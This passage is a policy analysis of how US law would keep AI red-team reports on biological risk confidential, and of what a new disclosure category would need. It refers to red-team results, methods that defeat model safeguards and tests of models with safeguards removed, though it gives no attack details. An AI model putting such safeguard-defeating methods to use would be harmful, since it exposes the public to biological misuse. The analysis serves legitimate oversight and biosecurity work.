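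In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to carry out a reporting requirement in President Biden's AI order. The rule would have required companies planning to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations to notify the bureau every quarter, then answer its questions about matters such as security and red-team results. Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, and the bureau never finalized the rule.

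Section 705(d) would have protected the reports. If a company asks for confidential treatment, or the president deems the information confidential, no one may publish or disclose it unless the president determines that withholding it is "contrary to the interest of the national defense". Anyone who willfully breaks this rule faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

The clause suits the sample report in several ways. A company can trigger the protection by asking for it and need not show that its transcripts are commercial. The language leaves officials little discretion, so it would probably qualify under Exemption 3, and it is old enough that it need not cite that exemption. The statute itself also bans disclosure, as the PCII statute does, which would weaken a leaker's whistleblower defense.

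The clause's shortcomings are just as relevant. It covers only information the government obtains under section 705, so a report volunteered to CAISI would not qualify. It limits disclosure but does not stop officials from using a candid report against the company. It has no procedure for sharing a finding with other developers who have the same weakness. Section 705 is also in a part of the Act that expires unless Congress renews it, and the chemical security program lost its protection through a similar lapse.

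### State reporting laws

California took a narrower approach in the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must also report critical safety incidents. Catastrophic risk includes a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon.

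The Act exempts these summaries and incident reports, as well as reports that employees make under its whistleblower provisions, from the California Public Records Act. The exemption depends on the type of report, so an official who receives a request does not have to decide whether a report is commercial or how dangerous releasing it would be.

State officials may share the reports with the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, but they must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. This is more flexible than the Defense Production Act clause, but reports are less protected once they reach the federal government, because a California exemption does not bind federal agencies. The federal copy would be subject to FOIA, and the agency holding it would have to find a separate exemption to withhold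 it.

California also asks for less than the 2024 federal proposal would have. The state receives only summaries, and these cover only risks from a developer's internal use of its models. A company doesn't have to send the transcripts from a biological test or the method that defeated its safeguards. This keeps the most dangerous material out of a state office that may not be equipped to guard it, but officials must largely trust the company's description. Developers must also publish safety frameworks and model reports. They may redact these to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify what they remove and keep the unredacted version for five years.

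The two laws therefore solve different problems. If the government ever demanded detailed evidence, the federal clause could protect it and punish anyone who leaked it. The California exemption already protects existing reports from requesters, but those reports contain less detail, and the exemption itself carries no penalty for a leak.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, signed in December 2025, also requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. The state's older, general public records law lets agencies withhold trade secrets and any record that "could endanger the life or safety of any person" if disclosed. The comparable federal exemption applies only to law enforcement records. A New York official could therefore refuse to release a transcript because it is dangerous, an argument that failed for the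 Navy in *Milner*.

### Federal bills pending in December 2026

Congress has considered several bills that would give the government more test results. One of the furthest developed is the FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Representative Lori Trahan. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and to add rules on containing models during tests, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026).

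By December 4, the bill had two main rivals, as the AI policy publication Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations. None is law, so developers cannot rely on their confidentiality terms for reports they submit now.

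Those terms will matter more than they do under a voluntary program, because a regulator would hold the results of its own tests as well as companies' reports. Exemption 4 often doesn't cover the regulator's test results, but a properly drafted nondisclosure clause could protect both kinds of record.

A promise not to use a report against its author would be harder to include, because under the MONITOR Act's approach the regulator would need to use a bad biological result to refuse approval. Evaluators could avoid some of the secrecy problem by reading transcripts inside the company and taking away only their conclusions, but anything they wrote down for the government would be a federal record.

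## Whether existing categories cover an AI biological report

Until Congress passes one of these bills, an agency that receives an AI biological report has to protect it with rules written for other subjects. This table compares the four main regimes on coverage, labeling, access, use, penalties and whether they block a FOIA request.

| Question | SSI | CVI | PCII | CUI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does it cover? | Information from security work whose release would harm transportation security | Information developed under the chemical facility program, which ended in 2023 | Nonpublic information about the security of critical infrastructure, volunteered to Homeland Security | Unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to control |
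| Who applies the label? | Anyone who holds it; TSA settles disputes | Anyone who held it | CISA's program office, after a check | The agency that creates or receives it |
| Who gets access? | Covered persons with a need to know | Trained users with a need to know | Trained government staff and contractors with a need to know | Anyone whose access serves a lawful government purpose |
| What uses are barred? | None for regulators; civil litigants must show substantial need | None for the program's own regulators; most civil suits | Other regulatory uses; direct use in civil suits | None under the general rules |
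| What happens after a breach? | Civil fines; discipline for federal employees | The same on paper, but CISA says it cannot enforce the rules | Up to a year in prison and loss of job, for federal employees only | Whatever the underlying law provides |
| Does it block FOIA requests? | Yes | Yes until 2023; uncertain since | Yes | Not by itself |

No court appears to have applied any of these regimes to an AI test report. The wording of a statute or regulation is still clear enough to settle some questions. The other answers are inferences from definitions and from rulings on other subjects.

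### Transportation and chemical security

The sample report as a whole is not SSI. TSA's statute covers information that comes from transportation security work, and a developer testing a model for biological risk is not doing that work. The Department of Transportation's parallel rule, which the National Archives' *CUI Category* page on SSI describes as covering disclosures "detrimental to transportation safety", has the same limit.

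A single transcript might be an exception. If a model had helped someone plan a biological attack on an airport, and the developer gave the transcript to TSA, the agency could probably protect it by using its power to add information to the SSI list. This is an inference, and the power would not help much, because it would not cover an equally dangerous transcript that had nothing to do with travel.

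No one can create new CVI, because the program behind it has ended. Even if the program were revived, CVI would not cover an AI biological report. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Security vulnerability assessments* requires a company to write an assessment once CISA decides that its chemical facility is high-risk, and an AI model is not a chemical facility.

### PCII and the health sector

PCII is harder to rule out. The government treats healthcare and public health as one of 16 critical infrastructure sectors. A biological attack could overwhelm hospitals, so a developer might argue that its report describes a threat to that infrastructure.

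The rule's wording in the Code of Federal Regulations mostly goes against this argument. It covers attacks on infrastructure "by either physical or computer-based attack or other similar conduct", and the infrastructure's ability to resist them. The definition mentions conduct that "threatens public health or safety", but only to describe which attacks on infrastructure count. A transcript about a pathogen reveals little about a hospital's security, even if an outbreak would fill the hospital with patients. The argument would probably work only for a transcript about getting past the defenses of a particular facility, such as a vaccine plant.

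The method section is more likely to qualify, because the rule also covers "protected systems", which include any software that directly or indirectly affects the viability of a critical infrastructure facility. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) write in *Load-Bearing* that AI is becoming essential to managing the energy grid, keeping transportation safe and protecting communications networks. If a power company depended on the developer's model, the model might already be a protected system. A technique that defeats its safeguards in a biological test might also make it misbehave at the power company, so the test could count as security testing of a protected system.

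The developer could then try to include the transcripts, because PCII protection extends to material "reasonably necessary to explain" the protected information, and the transcripts show how serious the weakness is. CISA might well agree, since it approved nearly every submission in the program's early years. But a judge might disagree, because the method can usually be explained without the full biological answers. This argument and both predictions are inferences.

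### The debate over designating AI

The argument for PCII would be stronger if the government recognized AI as critical infrastructure in its own right. As of August 2026 AI was not one of the 16 sectors. That month, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone* (2026) urged the president to add it. The group, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, relied on a four-part test that CISA had proposed for new sectors:

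- The sector's assets and systems provide common functions to the economy, government or society.
- Disrupting them would do debilitating harm to security, the economy, or public health or safety.
- Existing rules do not adequately manage the sector's risks.
- The sector would benefit from the coordination that comes with designation.

Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that AI qualifies as a critical infrastructure sector because hospitals, banks and the military increasingly rely on a handful of models, so one flaw could spread widely. The sector it proposes would include model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the systems developers use to evaluate models, data centers and chip factories.

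CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, has taken a narrower view. He described AI as something "generated and derived" from infrastructure, according to GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*. He said the things AI needs to work, such as data centers and communications networks, are "probably critical". He also said CISA was moving from labeling whole industries to identifying the systems whose loss would do the most damage.

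Two former officials expect at least the leading developers to be designated critical infrastructure eventually. In CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, Bob Kolasky, a former CISA official and co-author of *Load-Bearing*, says he believes companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic will be designated. Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, thinks the government will cover advanced models through a new sector or an existing one, such as information technology. But he predicts a fight over which department would be in charge. He says space companies have had great difficulty getting their own sector because every agency has to agree on a lead.

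The government may not need a new sector. In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security launched ANCHOR-CI, a program for working with infrastructure companies. Hayden said the program lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors. The test under the PCII rule is whether losing a system would have a debilitating impact, not whether it is on a list, so a designation would be useful evidence but would not settle the question.

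Designation also would not make every biological finding eligible. It is justified by the damage that would follow if AI systems failed or attackers corrupted them, whereas a biological report mostly describes harm a model could do while running normally. Designation would therefore protect the method section, which describes a security weakness, more than the transcripts.

The administration plans an information sharing and analysis center for AI companies, which might give developers another way to submit findings. Andersen told reporters that there was no timeline for the center, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The PCII rule lets such a center submit information on its members' behalf and protects their identities, so a developer could report a weakness through it without contacting CISA directly.

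### Searching the CUI registry

The National Archives lists more than 120 CUI categories. Several concern nuclear information, and others cover toxic substances, ammonium nitrate and assessments of water systems. None is specifically for biological agents, biosecurity or AI. The latest entry in the National Archives' *CUI Registry* change log is from September 2022, before ChatGPT's release.

The best fit is General Proprietary Business Information. The National Archives' *CUI Category* page for it lists material relating to a company's products, including research, development and performance specifications. All four parts of the sample report are about a product, so an agency could probably mark its copy under this category. The DoD CUI Program's *General Proprietary Business Information* includes trade secrets, processes and operations among its examples. The Trade Secrets Act also covers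 these and makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information without legal authority.

That category protects business secrets, however, and a transcript can be dangerous without containing any. Export controls fit the danger better. The DoD CUI Program's *Export Controlled* category covers unclassified information whose export could harm national security or efforts to prevent the spread of weapons. *Controlled Items*, a guide from Oregon Health & Science University, explains that the Commerce Department's rules cover listed pathogens and toxins and related technology. Some transcripts might contain such technology, but many would not, because the rules generally exempt published information and a vague or mistaken answer might not count as technology.

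Export controls have an advantage over the other CUI categories because they can apply to the developer's own copy. Boston University, for example, warns its researchers that they may need a license to share a company's proprietary technology with a foreign national. But export controls do not stop an American employee from showing a transcript to another American.

An export restriction is not by itself a FOIA exemption. A statute lets the Defense Department withhold certain export-controlled technical data with military or space uses. It might cover some transcripts that department holds, but it would not cover those held by the Commerce Department.

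The Information Systems Vulnerability Information category sounds right for the method section, but it probably fits a weakness in a commercial product less well than one in a system the government uses. It would not cover biological answers.

### A biodefense exemption with an expiration date

One statute comes much closer to exempting dangerous biological findings. The U.S. Code section *Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority* governs an office in the Department of Health and Human Services that supports vaccines and other defenses against biological attack. Under one of its provisions, Exemption 3 covers certain information that could compromise national security and would reveal significant, little-known weaknesses in medical or public health defenses.

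The information must be relevant to the department's programs and of a listed type, such as technical data from the office's own research or "security and vulnerability assessments". If the sample report showed how someone could get around an existing vaccine, the department could argue that it was a vulnerability assessment. That would be a reasonable inference. The argument would not depend on whether the report was commercial or who had written it, so it could protect a government tester's findings as well as a company's.

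The provision would not cover everything in the transcripts, because help with making a known pathogen may be dangerous without revealing any new weakness in the country's defenses. The provision also lets the department withhold information from the public but does not limit how regulators use that information.

The larger problem is that the provision may have expired. Congress moved its expiration date to January 19, 2024, in a law passed two months earlier, and unless Congress has extended it again, it no longer protects anything. An agency would need to check whether the provision is still in force before promising a developer confidentiality.

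### Three versions of the report

The protection available also depends on how the government gets the report. This table compares a report that the developer volunteers, one that it must submit and one that a federal tester writes.

| Protection | Volunteered | Required by law | Written by a federal tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCII | Possible for the method section if sent to CISA (inference) | Unavailable if Homeland Security compels the report (settled) | Unavailable, because federal agencies are not among the permitted submitters (settled) |
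| CUI marking | Probably available for the agency's copy (inference) | The same | Possible from the moment of writing, if a category fits (settled) |
| Exemption 4 | Good for the fixes, doubtful for the transcripts (inference) | Much the same, except for anything the law makes public (inference) | Does not cover results the government generates itself (settled) |

If the developer voluntarily sends the sample report to the Commerce Department's testing center, Exemption 4 will protect the list of planned fixes best, because rivals could learn from the future product changes it describes. It will protect the scores least if the developer has published similar figures, because the developer then cannot say that it keeps such scores private.

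The outcome for the method section may depend on where a requester sues. FOIA allows people to sue where they live or do business, where the records are, or in Washington. In Washington, the developer could cite the ruling on nuclear plant operators' safety reports and argue that its business similarly depends on its models being safe. In California, a judge would have to ask whether the information was made for sale or describes a sale. A method for getting past a model's refusals does not obviously fit either description. If the developer bought the tests from another company, it could argue that the findings were a product. A judge might accept that argument, though it seems strained.

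The transcripts are harder to protect in either court, because the harm they could do is not commercial. The developer might protect them better by sending them to the FBI. If the FBI compiled them to help prevent an attack, it could try to withhold them under Exemption 7(F), for law enforcement records. That argument depends on Justice Alito's reading in *Milner*, which the Supreme Court has not adopted.

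No federal law currently requires developers to submit these reports. If Congress passed one without a confidentiality clause, Exemption 4 could still apply, because "obtained from a person" includes information the government demands. The court in the nuclear case gave more protection to information companies volunteered, but the test the Supreme Court adopted in 2019 does not make that distinction. The main difference would be that a developer can negotiate an assurance of privacy in a voluntary agreement, while a reporting law might not offer one.

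A PCII submission counts as voluntary even if another department has demanded the same information, so a developer that had to report to the Commerce Department could still volunteer a second copy to CISA. The Commerce Department could keep using the first copy to enforce the law.

In May 2026, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed agreements extending its testing to Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Developers may supply models with some or all safeguards removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). The results could show what a model can do even if the public version would refuse to answer.

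In a report on such a test, Exemption 4 can protect technical details that the developer supplied, but not the tester's scores and conclusions. Whether it protects the transcripts is less certain, because federal staff write the questions but a company's unreleased product produces the answers. The 1969 ruling on hearing aids suggests that the government owns what it learns by testing a private device. If the developer ran the model on its own servers and sent back the answers, it could better argue that the government had obtained them from a company. Until a court decides, the center should not promise that Exemption 4 will cover the transcripts.

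Outside Exemption 4, the center still has classification and, if its agreement qualifies, the five-year protection for joint research.

### What falls outside every category

Neither the CUI rules nor the PCII rules require the developer to protect its original report, or the testers it hired to protect their copies. The developer can rely on its contracts and on trade secret law, but it decides how strict those contracts are.

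**Academics and nonprofits.** A university biologist who finds that a public model gives dangerous answers may have no commercial interest in the finding. If she warns an agency, Exemption 4 probably will not protect her report, and the proprietary business category will not fit it either. A nonprofit is in a better position if its work has commercial value to its members, as the work of the nuclear operators' group did. Any private person can seek PCII protection, and the information need not be commercial, but the biologist would still have to connect her finding to critical infrastructure. Academics like her may therefore get the least protection, even though they are the most likely to report a danger without being asked.

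**Civil lawsuits.** Someone suing the developer could demand the sample report, since neither a FOIA exemption nor a CUI marking prevents a court from ordering a company to hand over its own documents. The developer could ask the judge for a protective order limiting access to the lawyers and their experts. Judges often grant such orders for trade secrets and confidential research, so the transcripts would probably stay private before trial. But judges decide case by case, so the developer cannot know the terms when it commissions the tests. PCII protection might keep the report out of evidence altogether, though it may not cover the company's own copy.

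If a federal agency shared the report with a state health department preparing for an outbreak, the state's public records law would apply. Other states may lack New York's exemption for records whose disclosure could endanger someone's life or safety. A CUI agreement can require the state to protect the report, but it generally cannot override a state statute.

Section 482 of title 6, part of the law that created the Department of Homeland Security, may offer a way around this. It covers federal information about terrorist threats and the means of preventing them. When an agency shares this information with a state under the section's procedures, the information remains under federal control, and state disclosure laws do not apply to it. A transcript in which a model helps with a biological weapon could reasonably qualify, though this is an inference. The federal agency would still need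 a FOIA exemption to withhold its own copy.

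## What a category written for AI biological findings would need

Congress designed the SSI, CVI and PCII rules to protect information about weaknesses in particular places and systems. A new category for AI biological findings could borrow from all three, but these findings do a different kind of damage when they leak, and a wider range of people need to see them.

### How AI findings differ from facility weaknesses

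A chemical plant's security plan helps someone attack only that plant, but a method that defeats an AI model's safeguards may work wherever people can use the model. It may sometimes work on other companies' models too, because models from different developers may share the same vulnerability, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). If one company fixes the vulnerability in its own model, the others may still be exposed.

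A plant manager can change procedures after a leak, but repairing a model does not make a leaked transcript less dangerous. The dangerous part may also be short enough to fit on one page, which a reader could photograph or memorize without triggering software that monitors for large downloads.

Other people may make the same finding with a different model. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical biological design tool whose dangerous abilities many more developers could reproduce within six to twelve months. Real models are also improving. In SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, successive generations of models have scored higher on an index that combines several biological tests. Secrecy therefore protects a finding only for a time, and an agency wastes that time if it does not warn the people who could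 use it to prepare.

When a water company finds a faulty remote-access system, the news matters mainly to the company, its regulator and other utilities with the same equipment. An AI biological finding may matter to a more varied group, including vaccine makers, companies that make DNA to order and must spot suspicious customers, and rival AI developers. Few of their staff have security clearances, some of the companies compete with each other, and some are abroad.

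### Coordinated disclosure

O'Brien and colleagues propose a reporting system loosely based on a custom in cybersecurity, where someone who finds a software flaw tells the maker privately and allows time for a repair before publishing. In their version, "finders" such as developers, hired testers and independent researchers would report dangerous AI abilities to a government "coordinator". The coordinator would pass important reports to "defenders", including federal agencies, AI companies and DNA synthesis companies. O'Brien and colleagues estimate the coordinator would need 15 staff and about $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports.

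In their biological scenario, academic testers discover the design tool's new abilities before its release. The coordinator alerts a group of agencies, which checks the finding in a government laboratory. The agencies then work with DNA companies to improve how they screen orders, and may ask the developer to limit who can use the tool. Some also explore whether the tool could help design vaccines.

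A report would list every test for dangerous abilities, the results, and the developer's current and planned safeguards. It would leave out the model's architecture, training data and training techniques, because thieves could use these to build a competing system. O'Brien and colleagues apply this principle of leaving out sensitive details to commercial secrets. It seems to suit transcripts too, since a first report can state that a model gave dangerous help with a broad type of task without including the help itself.

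### A statute and a definition

A regulation alone would not block a FOIA request. After *MacLean*, it also would not let an agency punish a federal employee who revealed a danger to the public. A statute could do both if it cited FOIA's Exemption 3 paragraph and prohibited disclosure in its own text. O'Brien and colleagues suggest using Exemption 4 to protect the trade secrets in a report, but that exemption would probably not cover a transcript that is valuable only to an attacker.

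A statute would be difficult to write because Congress would have to define the category without knowing what future models can do. Many of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed thought existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. A vague definition could lead companies to report too much to avoid penalties for not reporting, or too little because they doubted that the legal protections applied. A threshold based on computing power would be clearer but cruder. EBRC's *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025) calls computing power a poor proxy for risk and capability a better one.

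One workable definition would cover nonpublic results from testing an AI model, if publishing them would significantly help someone cause large-scale biological harm. This would leave out most overall scores and merely embarrassing findings. Congress could add the SSI statute's ban on using a label to conceal lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment. Officials would still have to decide what counts as significant help, so the people affected would need a way to challenge those decisions.

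### The developer's own copy

A transcript does the same harm whether it leaks from an agency or from the company that produced it. The SSI and CVI rules therefore require companies to guard their own copies, and a rule for AI findings could do the same.

But if that duty began only when a developer submitted a report, the developer could avoid it by not reporting, or by not running the test. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven US security regimes, including one for chemicals. They warn that strict requirements can deter companies from joining a voluntary program. To avoid penalizing developers for reporting, Congress could apply the duty to all large developers, whether or not they report, and limit it to transcripts and unrepaired methods.

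Hired testers would also need to protect their copies. In a policy framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) proposed security requirements for outside evaluators and anyone else who gets access to a model with its safeguards reduced or removed.

The same duty would be much harder to justify for a university biologist who found dangerous answers by using a public model. A federal ban on discussing her own discovery would raise serious First Amendment questions. The government could instead ask her to sign an agreement before giving her anything it knows about the finding, such as which other models have the same weakness.

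### Separate labels for separate parts

One label on the whole sample report would either hide the scores or expose the transcripts. FOIA already requires agencies to release the parts of a record that they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. The AI company xAI has similarly written that it may redact its safety publications while giving unredacted versions to vetted testers or government agencies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which quotes this policy, scored the company at only 25 percent for sharing information with governments and other developers, partly because the policy says "may" so often.

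More labels mean more chances for error, and the Defense Department's auditors found the required CUI block missing from nearly half the documents they checked. Four files with one label each would be easier to handle than one file with every paragraph marked. The developer could propose the labels, and one trained office could confirm them, as the PCII office does.

That office should also consider what the files reveal together. The scores might show that a model is weak on one broad topic, and the list of fixes might show that the repair is months away. Each could be harmless alone, but an attacker could use both to choose a target. This is a reason to withhold the repair date, but not to restrict all four files.

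### Access by role and training

Access rules like those for CVI would let a trained engineer at a rival company read the method section. For the transcripts, the agency could add a background check and a list of named readers.

Most defenders would not need the transcripts. A DNA company needs to know which kinds of orders to examine more closely, a vaccine maker needs to know which defenses are in doubt, and a rival developer needs enough of the method to test its own model. The agency could write a different version for each. This would take time and expertise, but it would greatly reduce the number of people who hold the dangerous text.

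Developers may still object to showing competitors where their models are weak. According to O'Brien and colleagues, AI companies have been reluctant to share test results with each other because they fear losing intellectual property and are unsure what antitrust law allows. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission assured companies that sharing information about cyber threats would not usually raise antitrust problems. A similar statement for AI findings would help, though O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that information about a model's abilities may be more commercially sensitive. The agency could also remove the developer's name, but there are so few leading developers that rivals might guess it.

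An access rule that covered only one agency would exclude many people who need the information. Participants at an expert roundtable on AI and biology said that responsibilities were fragmented across agencies, jurisdictions and companies (Federation of American Scientists, 2026). The law could name the roles that qualify for access in each, so that a state health official would not have to wait for two federal departments to decide who could send her a warning.

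### Isolated storage and breach notices

The intrusion into CISA's chemical security system showed the risk of keeping many companies' weaknesses in one online tool. O'Brien and colleagues would give the coordinator only the information it needs to sort reports. The transcripts could then stay on an offline system at the developer, where authorized officials and scientists would go to read them.

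This arrangement would slow down people who may be in a hurry, and it would leave the evidence with the company that has the most reason to alter it. A digital fingerprint would help the agency detect changes. The developer would run each transcript through a program that computes a short code from the text, and give the code to the agency. If anyone later changed a word, the code would no longer match. The fingerprint would not reveal whether the developer had left out a transcript, so inspectors would still need to look at the test records.

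If someone does break in, the people at risk need to hear quickly. CISA took nearly five months to write to chemical facilities after a break-in. Under the agreements that O'Brien and colleagues recommend for voluntary reports, an agency that mishandled a report would have to notify the coordinator immediately and then investigate under set procedures. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft released in June, would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Agencies that lose a developer's findings could face deadlines at least as short.

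Early notices are often wrong about what an intruder took, and the intruder could learn from a public one which files are worth reading. A confidential warning to the affected developers and defenders within 72 hours, followed by a public notice once the facts are clearer, would reduce both problems. Defense contractors already have a 72-hour limit for reporting cyber incidents.

### Expiration, review and appeal

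Congress might well put an expiration date on a program to collect AI findings, because it may want to revisit the program as models change. The protection for findings already collected should not expire, and Congress could copy the clause in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 that keeps old submissions protected after the act lapses.

Permanent protection, like that for Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII), can keep information secret long after the reason for secrecy has gone. Review dates would help, and different parts of a report need different ones. The list of fixes could become public once the developer has made them. An official could review the method section after a year and the transcripts every two or three years.

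Congress would have to decide what happens when an agency misses a review. Automatic release would give officials a strong reason to finish reviews on time, and it would be reasonable for the list of fixes. Releasing the transcripts this way would be reckless, because an overworked office could cause an irreversible leak by missing a deadline. For transcripts, the law could instead require the agency to report each missed review to Congress.

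People who disagree with a label also need to be able to appeal to someone outside the agency. The inspector general had no such option in the dispute over the Kennedy airport audit. The proposal for biosecurity data levels includes a right to appeal. A panel for AI findings could hear from developers who think a label is too weak and researchers who think it is too strict.

Such a panel would need biologists, AI security specialists and people who understand public-records law, and most of them would have ties to a developer or a funding agency. Each additional reader of the transcripts would increase the risk of a leak. The panel could limit that risk by reading the transcripts only where the developer stores them. It could publish a short account of each decision, describing the dispute in general terms.

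### Congress and inspectors general

In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups complained that neither the public nor lawmakers have meaningful insight into what unreleased models can do. Congress cannot tell whether an agency is handling dangerous findings well without reading them. The SSI and PCII laws both allow congressional access, and a new law could state that committees with jurisdiction, the Government Accountability Office and inspectors general may see all four parts of a report.

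Agencies will worry about leaks, and TSA's dispute with Representative Chaffetz shows how little they can do when a member of Congress publishes something they consider protected. The usual compromise for very sensitive material is to let members and a few staff read it in a secure room, which should be enough for the transcripts. Committees could receive the other three parts in the ordinary way.

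Access for inspectors general matters more if the statute itself prohibits disclosure, because that prohibition removes most of the whistleblower protection that saved MacLean. An official who thinks an agency is ignoring a dangerous finding needs somewhere else to take it. An inspector general's office did not help MacLean, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that AI experts do not normally staff the government's existing hotlines. They recommend a separate unit that would recognize a serious report and know when to escalate it.

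### May regulators and courts use the report?

Suppose the developer in the example learns in May that a simple method defeats its model's biological safeguards. It sends the sample report to an agency in June and releases the model in July without fixing the safeguards. In September, someone uses the method and people are hurt. The report is the best evidence of what the company knew. The law must specify whether a regulator can use the report to fine the company, and whether the victims can use it in court.

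Published proposals differ on how much protection from regulatory liability companies should get. O'Brien and colleagues want the coordinator to ensure that companies "do not risk regulatory liability" by sharing results. A shorter version of their plan, the Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, argues that a company that fears such liability could tell no one about a danger. It recommends protections like those in the 2015 cybersecurity law, which protects against only specific kinds of regulatory liability.

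SecureBio would offer a safe harbor from liability only to developers that submit their models for testing and address the risks testers find. Anthropic proposed exempting incident reports from public-records laws but opposed any immunity or safe harbor for companies that comply with federal rules. Its June framework would let an agency seek fines or stop further releases if an evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe. Anthropic's later position may be softer. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes a leaked draft bill that the company had been circulating, and argues that the bill might make it harder than it is now to block a dangerous model. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) treats liability for severe harms as the backstop in a system of AI rules, with no blanket safe harbor.

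Some of this disagreement is about two different kinds of protection. A safe harbor means a company does not have to pay even if the evidence against it is strong. A use restriction like PCII's only keeps one document out of the case, so the company can still lose if the other side proves the same facts another way. A law could include either without the other.

Under a **PCII-style bar**, neither the regulator nor the victims could use the June report. The developer's lawyers would have little reason to water it down, and the regulator would learn of the weakness before the model's release. But the regulator could do little except ask for a repair. If it later fined the developer, the developer could argue that officials had relied "indirectly" on the report.

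The victims might have no other way to prove what the developer knew in June, so the bar could protect a developer from the consequences of ignoring its own warning.

It would also stop a regulator from using a developer's report to block a dangerous model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three of the main bills in Congress would give a regulator the power to block such models.

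Under **full use**, the regulator could cite the June report when it imposed a fine, and the victims could obtain it for their lawsuit. The developer would have a strong reason to fix the model before releasing it, because the report would prove that the developer had known of the danger.

A developer would also have an incentive to learn less about its model's risks. It could run fewer tests, stop testing when the results look bad, or have its lawyers edit the conclusions until they make no definite claims. A duty to report helps only partly, since a developer can comply by submitting the results of a shallow test. O'Brien and colleagues would add penalties for inaccurate reports and ways of checking that a report is complete.

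Experience with the PCII and chemical security programs does not show how strong this effect would be. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that companies might worry less about reporting to the federal AI testing center, because the standards agency that houses it is not a regulator. That advantage would shrink if Congress put a new regulator in the same department and the center and the regulator shared files.

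Congress could adopt a middle rule that protects the document but leaves the underlying facts open to use. Courts already treat legal advice this way. A company's letter to its lawyer is privileged, but the company cannot hide an event by describing it in the letter. Under this rule, no one could use the developer's report, or the opinions and conclusions in it, to prove a case against the developer. The regulator and the victims could still demand the original test records, the emails about them and the minutes of the meeting that approved the July release. These groups do not propose this rule, which is an inference from the precedents and from the weaknesses of the two alternatives.

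It would need several additions to work:

- The developer would have to keep its test records for a set number of years. Otherwise it could report a danger, delete the originals and leave only the protected copy.
- The regulator could act on the report to prevent harm, for example by ordering a delay or a repair, even though it could not use the report as evidence for a fine.
- The protection would end if the developer lied in the report or broke a promise to fix the problem.
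- Officials could use the report as a lead. If they could not, every later investigation would begin with an argument about where the idea came from.

The table applies the three rules to the example.

| Question | PCII-style bar | Middle rule | Full use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the regulator stop the July release because of the report? | Not without consent | Yes | Yes |
| Can it fine the developer afterward? | Only with evidence from elsewhere | Yes, using the original test records | Yes, using the report |
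| Can the victims prove what the developer knew? | Probably only from other records | Yes, from the original test records and emails | Yes, from the report as well |
| What is the main drawback? | A company can ignore its own warning | Disputes over what counts as the protected document | Companies may test less and write less |

Lawyers would argue about how the middle rule applies to the transcripts, because they are part of the report but also original records of what the model did. The sensible reading is that they are facts, so the regulator and the court could use them. A judge could control who saw them with a procedure like the one for SSI, so that victims could rely on a transcript without the public being able to read it.

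The middle rule offers little protection to a developer that knew of a danger and released the model anyway, as in this case, because an opponent who can demand the test records may hardly need the report. It offers more to a developer that finds a problem, speculates frankly in its report about how bad it could be, and then fixes it. Opponents could not quote that speculation, which is the kind of candor the government most needs.

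For volunteered reports, the middle rule seems best. For reports that the law requires, a regulator should have full use, because it would make little sense to require test results for judging a model's safety and then bar the regulator from using them that way. Even then, Congress could apply the middle rule to private lawsuits, so that a developer could report candidly to its regulator without also preparing its opponents' case in court.

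### RAND's framework for deciding what to publish

Coordinated disclosure determines who should hear about a danger early, but not what the public should eventually read. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for deciding what to make public. The method was developed at RAND, a research organization that does some biosecurity work of its own.

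Researchers answer up to 26 questions about what harm their findings could do, who might misuse them and what benefits would be lost if they were withheld. They also score the likelihood of misuse and the seriousness of the consequences, each from 1 to 5. A grid combines the two scores into a level of risk, which leads to one of four recommendations:

- proceed with no restriction;
- publish the results without hazardous details, such as methods or data;
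- share the results only with people who need to know them;
- do not do the research.

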